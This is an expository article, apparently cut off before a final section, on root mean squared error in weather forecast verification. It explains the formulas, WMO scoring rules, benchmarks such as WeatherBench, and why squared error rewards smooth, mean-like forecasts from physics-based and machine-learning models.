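# Root Mean Squared Error in Weather Forecast Verification and Its Bias Toward Smooth Forecasts

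## Deterministic forecasts and how their error is computed

Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the usual measure of how much a weather forecast differs from the weather that follows. It is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome at each place. RMSE has the same units as the variable being forecast, so an RMSE of 2 °C means that the errors in a temperature forecast are roughly that size. Weather centres use RMSE to compare their models, and developers of machine-learning models use it to compare their systems with older, physics-based ones.

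Blurring a forecast map can lower its RMSE without adding any information about the coming weather. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) tested this in *GraphCast* by fitting blurring filters that minimised the RMSE of their own machine-learning model, GraphCast, and of HRES, the leading physics-based forecast at the time. GraphCast kept its lead on most variables, but the gap generally narrowed because blurring helped HRES more. A forecast with a lower RMSE from blurring is not necessarily better. Du, Kim and colleagues (2025), who build a competing model, argue in *WeatherMesh-3* that a blurry forecast is often less useful to forecasters than a sharper one with a slightly higher RMSE.

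### Forecasts, grids and analyses

A deterministic forecast gives a single value for each variable, place and time, with no statement of uncertainty. It comes from one run of a model that represents the atmosphere as numbers at the points of a grid. GraphCast's grid has a point every quarter of a degree of latitude and longitude, which gives 721 rows of 1,440 points, about 28 km apart at the equator. Each point has 227 values. The lead time is the time between the start of the forecast and the moment it describes. For example, a forecast that starts at midnight on Monday and describes midnight on Thursday has a lead time of 72 hours. Errors grow with lead time, so a score is hard to interpret unless the lead time is given.

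Checking such a forecast requires a value for the real atmosphere at each grid point, which no instrument network supplies. Weather centres therefore combine an earlier short-range forecast with the latest observations to produce an analysis, the best gridded estimate of the atmosphere at a given time. They start the next forecast from this analysis and later treat it as the truth when checking earlier forecasts. A reanalysis applies one fixed version of this procedure to decades of past observations, which gives a consistent record. The most widely used reanalysis, ERA5 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), has hourly fields from 1940 onwards on a quarter-degree grid.

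Centres exchange their scores under common rules from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). WMO (2023) requires each centre to check its upper-air forecasts against its own analysis on a 1.5° grid, with points about 167 km apart at the equator. Most models run on much finer grids, so centres first convert their output to the coarser grid. The conversion must keep features of that size and add no further smoothing. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) adopted the same grid for *WeatherBench 2*, a public benchmark for weather models. They found that absolute scores change considerably with the resolution of the comparison, while the relative differences between models stay consistent.

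The rules also require a check against observations, which come from balloon-borne instruments called radiosondes for the upper air and from weather stations for the surface. The centre compares each observation with the model value at the nearest grid point. For station temperatures, it also corrects the forecast for height, at 0.0065 °C per metre, because the model's terrain is smoother than the real terrain. If the station stands 200 m above the model's ground, the correction lowers the forecast by 1.3 °C. Observations are a more independent test than an analysis, which shares some of the biases of the model used to produce it. But observations are sparse over the oceans, and most published comparisons of global models use analyses.

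### The RMSE formula

ECMWF's *Score definitions and requirements* gives the official formula. With f for the forecast, o for the analysis, and i running over the grid points, it is

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(f_i-o_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i}},\qquad w_i=\cos\theta_i$$

where θ is the latitude. The quantity under the root is the mean squared error (MSE).

The weights correct for differences in the area each grid point represents. Every row of a latitude-longitude grid has the same number of points, but the circles of latitude shrink towards the poles in proportion to the cosine of the latitude. At 60° the circle is half as long as at the equator, so each point represents half the area. Points poleward of 60° make up a third of the grid but cover only 13% of the globe, so equal weights would give polar weather too much influence on a global score. Rasp and colleagues compute each cell's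 area from the sines of its upper and lower latitudes, which gives the same weights except in the rows at the poles. Scores against station observations weight all stations equally, because a station does not represent a grid cell.

An invented example with four grid points shows the arithmetic, here for air temperature in °C.

| Point | Latitude | Weight | Forecast | Analysis | Error | Squared error | Weight × squared error |
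|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1.0 | 24 | 23 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0° | 1.0 | 24 | 25 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 60° N | 0.5 | 11 | 7 | +4 | 16 | 8 |
| D | 60° N | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

The last column adds up to 12 and the weights to 3, so the MSE is 4 and the RMSE is 2.0 °C. Without the weights, the RMSE would be the square root of 22/4, or 2.35 °C. Point C contributes two thirds of the weighted total, even at half weight, because an error four times as large is sixteen times as large when squared.

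Wind has direction as well as speed, so the vector wind error adds the squared errors of the eastward and northward components before averaging. If a model forecasts a westerly wind of 10 m/s and the actual wind is southerly at 10 m/s, the error in wind speed is zero, but the vector error is 14 m/s.

### Averaging over many dates

A published RMSE usually covers a year of forecasts. It can be computed either by averaging the RMSEs for individual dates or by averaging the MSE over all dates and then taking the square root.

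Averaging the daily RMSE can rank models differently from averaging the daily MSE and then taking the square root, which gives the pooled RMSE. Suppose that one model has an RMSE of 1 °C on one date and 7 °C on another, while a second model has 4.5 °C on both. The first model has the lower average daily RMSE, at 4 °C against 4.5 °C. But its average MSE is (1 + 49)/2 = 25 °C², so its pooled RMSE is 5 °C, while the second model's is still 4.5 °C. In general, the square of the pooled RMSE equals the square of the average daily RMSE plus the variance of the daily values. The pooled RMSE is therefore never the smaller of the two, and it heavily penalizes a model with occasional very bad days.

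WMO prescribes averaging the MSE before taking the square root, and WeatherBench 2 follows it. Lam and colleagues instead averaged the daily RMSE values, as did Du and colleagues and the first version of WeatherBench. The choice matters much less in real data than in the example. Rasp and colleagues compared the two methods and found an average difference below 2%. That is still enough to make a comparison between two papers unreliable when the models differ by only a percent or so.

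### Climatology, anomaly correlation and skill

An RMSE of 2 °C may be excellent in a stormy winter and poor in the tropics, where temperature hardly changes from day to day. Judging an RMSE therefore requires some idea of what is normal, such as climatology, the long-term average for a place and season. Rasp and colleagues compute climatology from ERA5 for 1990 to 2019, separately for each grid point, day of the year and time of day, and smooth it over a 61-day window. An anomaly is a forecast or analysis minus climatology.

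The anomaly correlation (ACC) measures how well the pattern of forecast anomalies f′ matches the pattern of observed anomalies o′:

$$\mathrm{ACC}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,f'_i\,o'_i}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_i w_i\,f'^{\,2}_i\right)\left(\sum_i w_i\,o'^{\,2}_i\right)}}$$

The anomaly correlation coefficient runs from +1 for a perfect match, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for an exactly opposite pattern. The official WMO version first subtracts the average anomaly over the whole area, a step that WeatherBench 2 and the GraphCast evaluation leave out. ECMWF advises its forecasters that a forecast scoring below 0.6 does not place highs, lows and other large weather systems well enough to be useful.

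Suppose that the climatological temperatures at the four points above are 26, 27, 5 and −1 °C. The forecast anomalies are then −2, −3, +6 and +2, the observed ones are −3, −2, +2 and +4, and the ACC is 32/√(53 × 33), or 0.77. Multiplying every forecast anomaly by two thirds pulls the forecast towards climatology. The ACC stays at 0.77 because the factor cancels in the fraction, but the RMSE falls from 2.35 to 1.86 °C. Squared error depends on the amplitude of the forecast anomalies as well as on their correlation with the outcome, and here reducing the amplitude alone lowered the error.

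A skill score expresses error relative to a reference forecast. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification* lists the usual unskilled references: random chance, climatology, and persistence, which assumes that the latest observed conditions will continue. In the example, a climatology forecast would have an RMSE of 2.77 °C, so the original forecast's error is 28% lower. Modellers also use a competing model as the reference. Lam and colleagues divide the difference between the two models' RMSE by the RMSE of the reference, so negative values mean the new model has the lower error. On their main test variable, GraphCast's error was about 7% to 14% lower than that of HRES.

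### The test variables and the models

That variable was the geopotential at 500 hPa (Z500), a measure of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up. Its highs and lows trace the large-scale flow that steers weather systems. The temperature at 850 hPa (T850), about 1.5 km up, shows warm and cold air masses with little influence from the ground. Most comparisons add two variables that people feel directly, the temperature 2 m above the surface and the wind at 10 m. Z500 varies smoothly over thousands of kilometres, but wind near the surface has much more fine detail, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

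Physics-based models start from the analysis and solve the equations of fluid motion and heat step by step. They use approximate formulas for processes too small for the grid, such as those inside clouds. The main example is ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and HRES is its high-resolution deterministic run, on a grid of about 9 km. In May 2026, ECMWF replaced the name HRES in its *Forecaster User Guide* with "Ensemble Control Forecast", which is a fully equivalent product, but the research literature on RMSE still mostly refers to HRES.

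Data-driven models learn to predict the next state of the atmosphere from past analyses, usually from ERA5. GraphCast takes the current state and the one six hours earlier, predicts the state six hours ahead, and then uses that prediction as input for the next step. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialised chip. Pangu-Weather has four networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and combines them to reach the forecast time in as few steps as possible. FuXi has separate networks for days 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 15. *Learning to Advect* (Pereira, Gaudreault and colleagues, 2026) groups Pangu-Weather and FuXi with the transformers, the type of network behind language models, and GraphCast with the networks that pass information along a mesh over the globe. ECMWF's own model, AIFS, belongs in the same group as GraphCast. It runs operationally beside the IFS,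 and its second version was introduced in May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

Comparing the two kinds of model requires choosing which analysis to treat as the truth. Data-driven models usually start from ERA5 and are trained to predict it, but HRES starts from ECMWF's operational analysis, which differs from ERA5. HRES would therefore have an error even at lead time zero if it were checked against ERA5. Lam and colleagues and Rasp and colleagues avoid this by checking HRES against its own analysis. Du and colleagues check both models against ERA5 and report that the data-driven model's RMSE is up to 37.7% lower than that of HRES, with the largest gain for 2 m temperature at one day. Part of that gain probably comes from the choice of reference, because the mismatch between the two analyses matters most at short lead times and persists for 2 m temperature.

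Starting from ERA5 can also give a forecast an advantage. At 00 and 12 UTC, ERA5's analyses use observations from up to nine hours later, compared with three hours for the operational system. This advantage lowered GraphCast's RMSE by up to 5%, and Lam and colleagues avoided it in their main comparison by starting their forecasts at 06 and 18 UTC.

An ensemble is a set of forecasts that sample the possible outcomes. ECMWF's consists of one control run and 50 other members, each with a slightly different starting state, and these differences grow over time. Probabilistic measures such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) are used to score the whole set. Averaging the members at each grid point gives the ensemble mean, a single map that can be scored like a deterministic forecast. The ensemble mean is not a realistic state of the atmosphere, because averaging removes many of the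 smaller features in each member. Yet Rasp and colleagues found that it has a lower RMSE than HRES at longer lead times, and that this advantage appears earlier for wind and humidity than for pressure and temperature. Its anomaly correlation is also high. In ECMWF's figures for Z500 from July 2023 to June 2024, the ensemble mean at day 9 scored about as well as a single member at day 7.

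## Why weather centres adopted RMSE

Weather maps had a different standard score before RMSE. In 1947 the US National Meteorological Center (NMC) began scoring its forecasts of sea-level pressure on their gradients, the differences in pressure from place to place. This score, called S1, was meant to evaluate the centre's human forecasters, according to Hirano's *The Limited-Area Fine-Mesh Model 36-Hour S1 Score Record*. NMC later applied it to computer models as well. RMSE has since replaced S1 almost everywhere, and some of the reasons are much stronger than others.

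### The S1 score

Teweles and Wobus (1954) described the score in *Verification of Prognostic Charts*, a prognostic chart being a forecast map. The formula is

$$S1=100\,\frac{\sum|e_G|}{\sum|G_L|}$$

where e_G is the error in the forecast pressure difference between two neighbouring points, and G_L is the forecast or observed difference, whichever is larger. A perfect map scores 0. Pressure differences matter to forecasters because they drive the wind.

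Suppose the pressure at three points in a row is 1000, 1008 and 1010 hPa, and the forecast was 1000, 1004 and 1010 hPa. The observed differences between neighbouring points are 8 and 2, and the forecast differences are 4 and 6. Each forecast difference is wrong by 4, so the errors add up to 8. The larger of the observed and forecast differences is 8 for the first pair of points and 6 for the second, which add up to 14. S1 is therefore 100 × 8/14, or 57. NMC's forecasters averaged 56.6 in 1966. Adding 5 hPa to the whole forecast would leave the score at 57, because an error that is the same everywhere doesn't change the differences between points.

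Hirano (1988), in *S1 Score Verification October 1975-December 1987*, says S1 is attractive in practice because it is easy to calculate and use. From 1964, NMC needed pressures at only 49 points over North America and the nearby oceans to calculate it.

S1 also gave forecasters little reason to flatten a map. A map with no gradients always scores 100. Suppose a forecaster expects a pressure difference of 8 hPa either between points A and B or between B and C, with equal chances. Committing to one place by drawing the full 8 hPa there gives an S1 of 0 half the time and 100 the other half, an average of 50. Hedging by drawing 4 hPa in both places gives 67 every time. Squared error reverses the ranking, because the squared errors in the pressure differences add up to 32 for the hedged map and to an average of 64 for the committed one. However, Hirano notes that noisier model fields had higher,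 and therefore worse, S1 scores.

Using the same score for decades lets a weather centre track its progress, as the US record shows. The annual average score for sea-level pressure fell from 65.3 in 1948 to 34.4 in 1993. It fell from 54.8 to 50.5 between 1977 and 1978, after NMC halved the grid spacing of its main model, and from 45.0 to 39.2 between 1986 and 1987, after NMC added layers to the model and improved its physics.

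S1 was less suitable for comparing models around the world. Its value depends on the number and spacing of the points, and it rises in summer, when gradients weaken. Global models also forecast temperature, wind and humidity at many levels, and RMSE can be used for all of these, unlike S1, which scores pressure gradients. ECMWF issued its first operational forecasts in 1979 and has tracked its progress since the early 1980s with the anomaly correlation of Z500. Centres came to publish that correlation alongside RMSE.

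### What the WMO rules require

WMO's member states made the exchange of scores more formal in 2011, when they set up a Lead Centre for verifying deterministic forecasts and chose ECMWF to run it. The aims were to give forecasters consistent information about different centres' models and to help the centres improve them. A draft of the procedures from the next year, WMO (2012), has the same mandatory upper-air scores as the current manual. WMO now requires the following:

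| Forecast | Mandatory scores | Recommended additions |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-air temperature and height, sea-level pressure | RMSE, mean error, anomaly correlation; S1 for sea-level pressure only | Mean absolute error, RMS anomalies, standard deviation of the fields |
| Upper-air wind | RMS vector error, mean error of wind speed | |
| Temperature at 2 m, wind at 10 m | RMSE, mean error, mean absolute error; for wind speed, also counts above thresholds | |
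| Precipitation | Counts above 1, 10 and 50 mm in 24 hours | |
| Ensembles | RMSE and anomaly correlation of the ensemble mean, spread, CRPS | Scores for the probability of passing a threshold |

Centres compute the upper-air scores daily for forecasts at 24-hour steps out to ten days, over nine areas including the tropics and Europe with North Africa. They send the results to the Lead Centre every month. The annual averages cover RMS errors at one, three and five days, for Z500 outside the tropics and for wind at one or two levels.

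The recommended column lists the measures that would reveal smoothing. In ECMWF's formula, the RMS anomaly is the square root of the average squared departure from climatology, which is close to what ECMWF calls forecast activity. If a centre's forecasts have smaller RMS anomalies than its analyses, they contain too little variability. None of the mandatory upper-air scores measures this directly, so a centre could lower its RMSE by smoothing and still meet every requirement.

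Scoring forecasts on the 1.5° grid removes part of RMSE's bias toward smooth forecasts. WMO chose this grid partly because it allows comparison with older, coarser forecasts and limits the computing needed. For models that represent the atmosphere as waves, the conversion removes all waves shorter than about 330 km, so blurring below that scale doesn't change the score, though smoothing at larger scales still does.

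Precipitation is the one mandatory variable for which WMO requires no RMSE. Rainfall is patchy, and forecasting a shower slightly away from where it falls can produce a large squared error. Threshold counts show how often the forecast and observed totals both exceeded a given amount, and how often only one did.

The manual also notes that a score from a limited number of dates is only an estimate. To find the margin of error, it suggests recomputing the score many times from random selections of the dates, drawn in blocks of three days. The blocks are necessary because a model that does badly one day often does badly the next, so consecutive days are not independent evidence.

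These rules may soon change. WMO's *Task Team on Reviewing NWP Standardized Verification* (NWP stands for numerical weather prediction) has been revising them since 2023. WMO's *Notification of the fourth session of the Commission for Observation, Infrastructure* (2026) lists amendments to the manual on the agenda for 23–27 November 2026. The revision also has to cover data-driven models, and a workshop meant to inform it, *Verification of AI-models in Operational Centers*, set out to examine how centres should adapt established practice to their forecasts.

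### How strong the arguments for RMSE are

RMSE has the same units as the variable, which makes it easy to read and is a reason to prefer it to S1 or a correlation. The mean absolute error also has these units, so they do not justify squaring the errors, and it is closer to what most people understand by a typical error. In the four-point temperature example, the weighted mean absolute error is 1.67 °C and the RMSE is 2.0 °C.

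A better justification is geometric. The errors at n grid points can be treated as the coordinates of a vector in n-dimensional space. By Pythagoras's theorem, the vector's length is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, and with equal weights the RMSE is this length divided by √n. The length stays the same if the errors are expressed as a set of waves instead of as values at points. The MSE is therefore the sum of the contributions from each spatial scale, which is not true of the mean absolute error. A drawback is that the length does not depend on where the errors are. An error of 4 °C at 100 adjoining points, as when a cold front arrives late, gives the same RMSE as the same error at 100 points scattered over the globe.

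The MSE also splits into the square of the mean error and the variance of the errors around that mean. In the four-point example, the mean error of +0.33 °C accounts for 0.11 of the MSE of 4, and the variance accounts for the other 3.89. Removing the bias would lower the RMSE only from 2.0 to 1.97 °C, so most of the error has another cause. This split is probably RMSE's most useful property in everyday work, since a constant bias is often easy to correct.

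Squared errors also appear in the procedure that produces the analysis. In its simplest form, for one temperature x, an earlier forecast x_b and an observation y, the analysis is the value of x that minimises

$$J(x)=\frac{(x-x_b)^2}{\sigma_b^2}+\frac{(x-y)^2}{\sigma_o^2}$$

where σ_b and σ_o are the expected sizes of the errors in the forecast and the observation. If the forecast is 10 °C with an expected error of 1 °C, and the observation is 13 °C with an expected error of 2 °C, the minimum is at 10.6 °C. The result lies closer to the forecast because the forecast is more reliable. If both errors follow a bell curve, 10.6 °C is also the most probable temperature.

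The formula for the analysis only partly resembles RMSE. It divides each squared difference by the expected squared error, and the full version also allows for errors that neighbouring points share. RMSE does neither, so an error of 2 °C counts the same in the tropics as in a Siberian winter. RMSE is convenient for a weather centre because the analysis already uses squared error, but this does not show that RMSE is the right way to judge a five-day forecast.

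Murphy (1988) examined the comparison with climatology in *Skill Scores Based on the Mean Square Error*. The skill score is

$$SS=1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{clim}}}$$

so a perfect forecast scores 1 and climatology scores 0. The four-point forecast has an MSE of 4 against 7.67 for climatology, a skill of 0.48. Its RMSE is only 28% lower than climatology's, so readers need to know whether a published percentage refers to MSE or RMSE.

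Any score can be turned into a skill score in this way. Hirano did it for S1, with the average of NMC's forecasters before the computer era as the reference, and found a skill of 45.7% for sea-level pressure in 1993. What squared error adds is a formula for where the skill comes from. If climatology is the average of the observations themselves, Murphy's result is

$$SS=r^2-\left(r-\frac{s_f}{s_o}\right)^2-\left(\frac{\bar f-\bar o}{s_o}\right)^2$$

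where r is the correlation between forecasts and observations, s_f and s_o are their standard deviations, and the bars mark averages. Murphy and Epstein (1989) extended the analysis to maps of anomalies. The last term is the penalty for bias. The middle term is a penalty for having the wrong amount of variability, but it disappears when s_f equals r times s_o, and not when the forecast varies as much as the real atmosphere. With a correlation of 0.6 and no bias, a forecast with realistic variability has a skill of 0.20. Reducing its variability to 60% of the real value raises the skill to 0.36.

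A skill of zero is therefore a harsh standard for a realistic forecast. An unbiased forecast that varies as much as the weather itself needs a correlation of 0.5 to match climatology. If it is uncorrelated with the weather, its skill is −1 and its RMSE is 41% above climatology's. A forecast with a correlation of 0.4 contains useful information, but an average of past weather would have a lower RMSE.

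### Telling forecasters how they will be scored

In *Forecast Evaluation*, Murphy and Daan (1985) required that forecasters receive a directive in advance telling them what to report, and that the score fit the directive. MSE fits a directive to forecast the mean of the possible outcomes, because the mean gives the lowest expected squared error. Mean absolute error fits a directive to forecast the median, the value with equal chances of a higher or lower outcome. Without a directive, two forecasters with identical beliefs could report different numbers, and the better score would go to whichever one guessed how the evaluators would mark the forecasts.

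CAWCR points out that deliberately forecasting fog too often at an airport may be justified when a missed case is very costly. Squared-error scores penalise such forecasts harshly, so a forecaster instructed to avoid missing fog would score badly even when doing the job well.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between models. Developers of a physics-based model try to reproduce the behaviour of the atmosphere, including the strength of its storms and fronts, so a single run represents one possible outcome. Training a model to minimise squared error in effect trains it to forecast the mean of the possible outcomes. A table of RMSE values for both kinds of model therefore compares forecasts made for different purposes, and RMSE suits only forecasts of the mean.

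### From weather centres to machine learning

*WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) brought the habit of scoring weather forecasts by RMSE into machine learning. Early studies had used different data and measures, so they were hard to compare. WeatherBench supplied ready-to-use ERA5 data, simple measures and reference forecasts from linear regression, deep learning and physics-based models. Its main task was to forecast Z500 and T850 three and five days ahead, with RMSE as the main score. Rasp and colleagues chose RMSE because it is easy to compute and resembles the quantity that most machine-learning models minimise in training. This similarity is convenient for developers, but it also means that the test has the same bias toward smooth forecasts as the training.

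The first benchmark made its main comparison on a 5.6° grid, with points about 625 km apart at the equator. That is too coarse to represent most fronts, so the benchmark could show little about lost detail in any case.

WeatherBench 2, which ECMWF staff helped write, followed established practice at the leading weather centres more closely in its choice of measures. The benchmark covers forecasts from 1 to 14 days ahead and provides open evaluation code, shared training and reference data, and a website for new results. RMSE remained the headline measure for most variables in deterministic forecasts. Precipitation again had a different score, which sorts rainfall into dry, light and heavy categories. The benchmark also included CRPS for ensembles and power spectra for checking the detail in a forecast, but developers who wanted to quote a single number would usually choose RMSE.

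### Live comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Several organisations now publish scores for forecasts as they come in, so developers can't tune a model to a test year they have already seen. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* ranks data-driven and physics-based models daily, using standard measures and open code. The US National Weather Service added public verification pages for its own AI models on 17 June 2026 (Levit, 2026, *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification*).

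ECMWF's public pages make smoothing easier to detect. In late 2025 they showed RMSE, anomaly correlation and forecast activity for AIFS and several outside models, covering Z500, T850, 2 m temperature and 10 m wind speed. A reader could check whether a model with a low RMSE also had low activity, which the WMO rules recommend but do not require. The range of models narrowed in May 2026, when ECMWF stopped running GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two other outside models.

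Some of ECMWF's comparisons still report RMSE alone. In *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?*, Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti (2025) compared 2 m temperature forecasts for summer 2025 from AIFS Single, the deterministic version of AIFS, and the physics-based IFS control, using ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth. AIFS had the lower average RMSE at every lead time in the middle and high latitudes of both hemispheres. Better forecasts of warm and cold areas could explain the lower RMSE, but so could a smoother temperature field, and the comparison included no measure of variability to distinguish the two.

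To see where the gains occurred, the authors computed each model's RMSE over the season at every grid point and found the share of points where AIFS did better. They repeated this for land, terrain below 500 m, richer areas and towns, and divided each share by the share for the whole region. For example, if AIFS did better at 70% of all points and 77% of low-lying points, the ratio would be 1.1.

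AIFS did better at more than half of the points in both hemispheres. In the northern hemisphere, the gains were more common over low, flat terrain than over mountains. At short lead times in the southern hemisphere, they were less common over land than over the region as a whole, though most of that difference had disappeared by day ten. The results for richer areas and towns were weaker and seemed to follow the results for land in general.

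Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suggest that the northern pattern may arise because weather stations are denser at low altitude, which gives the analysis more observations there. They also see the weakness over mountains as a reason to give AIFS a finer grid. The average RMSE for the hemisphere is a poor guide for a user in a mountain valley who is deciding which model to trust.

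## Why RMSE favours the average of the possible outcomes

Murphy's formula shows that a forecast reaches its highest skill when it varies less than the real atmosphere, because every forecast is uncertain. When several outcomes are possible, the single value with the lowest expected squared error is their average, even if that value could never occur.

### The proof

Let Y be the temperature that will occur at some place and x the forecast. Given everything the forecaster knows, Y has mean μ and variance σ². Splitting the error Y − x into (Y − μ) + (μ − x), squaring it and averaging over the possible outcomes gives

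$$E[(Y-x)^2]=E[(Y-\mu)^2]+2(\mu-x)\,E[Y-\mu]+(\mu-x)^2=\sigma^2+(\mu-x)^2$$

The middle term is zero because Y − μ averages to zero. The variance σ² does not depend on the forecast, and (μ − x)² is zero only when x equals μ. The best forecast is therefore the conditional mean μ, the average of the outcomes still possible given what the forecaster knows.

Suppose there is a 75% chance that cloud will persist tonight and the lowest temperature will be 12 °C, and a 25% chance that the sky will clear and it will be 4 °C. A forecast of 12 °C will probably be exactly right, but its expected squared error is 16. Forecasting the mean, 10 °C, reduces the expected squared error to 12, which is the variance, even though neither outcome is 10 °C.

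The same result holds for a whole map. Whatever the latitude weights, a map's expected MSE is lowest when the expected squared error at each point is lowest, so the map with the lowest expected MSE shows the conditional mean at every point. The calculation doesn't require neighbouring values to form a possible weather pattern.

The mathematics also determines how smooth the best forecast is. Over many dates, the variance of the weather splits into a predictable and an unpredictable part:

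$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+E[\sigma^2]$$

The variance of the best forecast is only the predictable part, Var(μ). If that is 36% of the total variance, the forecast's standard deviation is 60% of the real one, as Murphy's formula gives for a correlation of 0.6. The predictable part shrinks with lead time, so the best forecast becomes smoother until no skill remains and the best forecast is climatology. ECMWF (2015) notes in its user guide that if the first ten days of a forecast are cold and rainy, the ensemble mean tends to show a return to milder and drier weather later on, because it drifts towards climatology.

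### Which forecast each score favours

Squared error is only one way to turn a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls any such rule a scoring function and examines which forecast does best under each. He builds on Murphy and Daan's argument that forecasters need a directive. A scoring function S is consistent for a summary of the possible outcomes, such as their mean, if reporting that summary t always gives the lowest expected score:

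$$E[S(t,Y)]\le E[S(x,Y)]\quad\text{for every forecast } x$$

| Scoring function | Penalty | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Square of the error | Mean |
| Absolute error | Size of the error | Median |
| Quantile loss at 90% | 0.9 per unit if the forecast is too low, 0.1 per unit if it is too high | Value with a 90% chance that the outcome is lower |

In the temperature example, the median is 12 °C, so absolute error favours a forecast of 12 °C, even though it does worse on squared error. But switching to absolute error doesn't guarantee more realistic maps. If a shower has a 40% chance of reaching each point in a region, the median rainfall is zero everywhere, so the map with the lowest expected absolute error has no rain.

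Other scores also favour the mean. Gneiting restates a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which says that under mild conditions a scoring function is consistent for the mean if and only if it has the form

$$S(x,y)=\phi(y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(y-x)$$

where φ is a convex function, one that curves upwards. Setting φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Other choices of φ make errors count more at high or low values, but the best forecast is still the mean. A weather centre therefore can't remove the incentive to average by moving to another score in this family.

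Weighting the squared errors by the outcome changes the best forecast, though not always usefully. Suppose the wind is equally likely to be 5 or 15 m/s, and an evaluator multiplies each squared error by the observed wind speed to give strong winds more importance. Under Gneiting's formula for weighted scores, the best forecast rises from 10 to 12.5 m/s. A forecaster who knows about the weighting would overstate the expected wind every time.

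Gneiting also shows that a mismatched score can fail to reward a forecaster who knows more. In a simulation of 100,000 days, three forecasters predicted a volatile asset value. A statistician knew the process that generated the values and forecast the true mean each day. An optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had the lowest average absolute error, at 0.96 against 0.97 for the statistician.

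The pessimist did well because the asset value was usually small and occasionally very large, which put the median at less than half the mean. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who reported the median instead had an absolute error of 0.86. Rainfall and wind speed also have skewed distributions, so the same mismatch can affect weather forecasts. Meteorologists have still mostly used squared error, which Gneiting found in 98 of the 109 forecasting papers in four meteorological journals in 2008.

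### The error of a realistic forecast

Suppose that a physics-based model is perfect, so that the forecast F from a single run and the real weather Y are independent draws from the same set of possibilities. Both have mean μ and variance σ². The variance of a difference between independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so

$$E[(F-Y)^2]=\sigma^2+\sigma^2=2\sigma^2$$

The conditional mean has an expected squared error of σ². A realistic forecast therefore has twice the MSE, and an RMSE larger by a factor of √2 (about 1.41), even though the model has no faults.

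In practice, a weather centre estimates the conditional mean by averaging an ensemble. The mean of M members has random error with variance σ²/M, so its expected MSE is (1 + 1/M)σ².

| Members averaged | Expected MSE, in units of σ² | RMSE of one member divided by RMSE of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 1.40 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.41 |

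Averaging only two members achieves half of the possible reduction in MSE. Ensemble size also affects comparisons between centres, because the mean of a larger ensemble has a slightly lower error even if its members are no better. *Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) corrects for this by multiplying the MSE of the ensemble mean by M/(M + 1), where M is the number of members.

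*Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) compares the formula with forecasts from a machine-learning model. For nine members, the predicted ratio is 1.34, and the measured ratio at day five was between 1.33 and 1.35 in every field. Two other versions of the model had ratios from 1.32 to 1.38. The theory assumes that the members differ from each other as much as they differ from the real weather, and these results suggest the assumption can hold closely in practice.

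The full 41% applies only when the single forecast is no better than any other member. ECMWF's control run starts from the best estimate of the atmosphere, near the centre of the ensemble. According to ECMWF, the members' spread around the control at first equals their spread around the ensemble mean, then gradually becomes 41% larger. Smoothing therefore brings little benefit early in the forecast. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) likewise find in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* that RMSE in the first one to three days is lowest for models that follow the weather accurately. Beyond about seven days, ensemble means have a considerably lower RMSE than the deterministic models in their comparison.

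### A storm that will hit one of two towns

Suppose a storm will bring 30 m/s winds to either town A or town B, with equal probability, while the other town stays calm. A forecaster can predict 30 m/s at one town and calm at the other, or predict the mean, 15 m/s, at both.

| Forecast | MSE if the storm hits A | MSE if the storm hits B | Expected MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s at A, calm at B | 0 | 900 | 450 |
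| 15 m/s at both | 225 | 225 | 225 |

A forecast that names one town is in effect a random draw from the possible outcomes, so its MSE is twice that of the mean. The pooled RMSE is 21.2 m/s for naming a town and 15 m/s for the mean. Forecasting the mean scores better only because it does not involve choosing a town, even though a wind of 15 m/s never occurs in either one.

Some machine-learning papers instead average the RMSE of individual dates, which produces a tie in this example. The forecaster who names a town has an RMSE of 0 on half the dates and 30 m/s on the others, so the average is 15 m/s, the same as for the mean forecast. The tie disappears on a large map with many independent storms, because about half of the forecaster's guesses are wrong on any given date and the daily RMSE of those guesses is always close to 21 m/s.

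Real ensembles show the same effect. ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* warns that when all members contain an intense low with gale-force winds, but in different positions, their mean shows only a shallow low with weak winds. In a five-day forecast from 10 June 2017, individual members had lows with pressures below 990 hPa, while the innermost contour of the ensemble mean was 995 hPa. The ensemble gave a probability above 75% of winds over 10 m/s west of Ireland, but the pressure gradients in the mean did not suggest such winds.

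### Four forecasts with the same information

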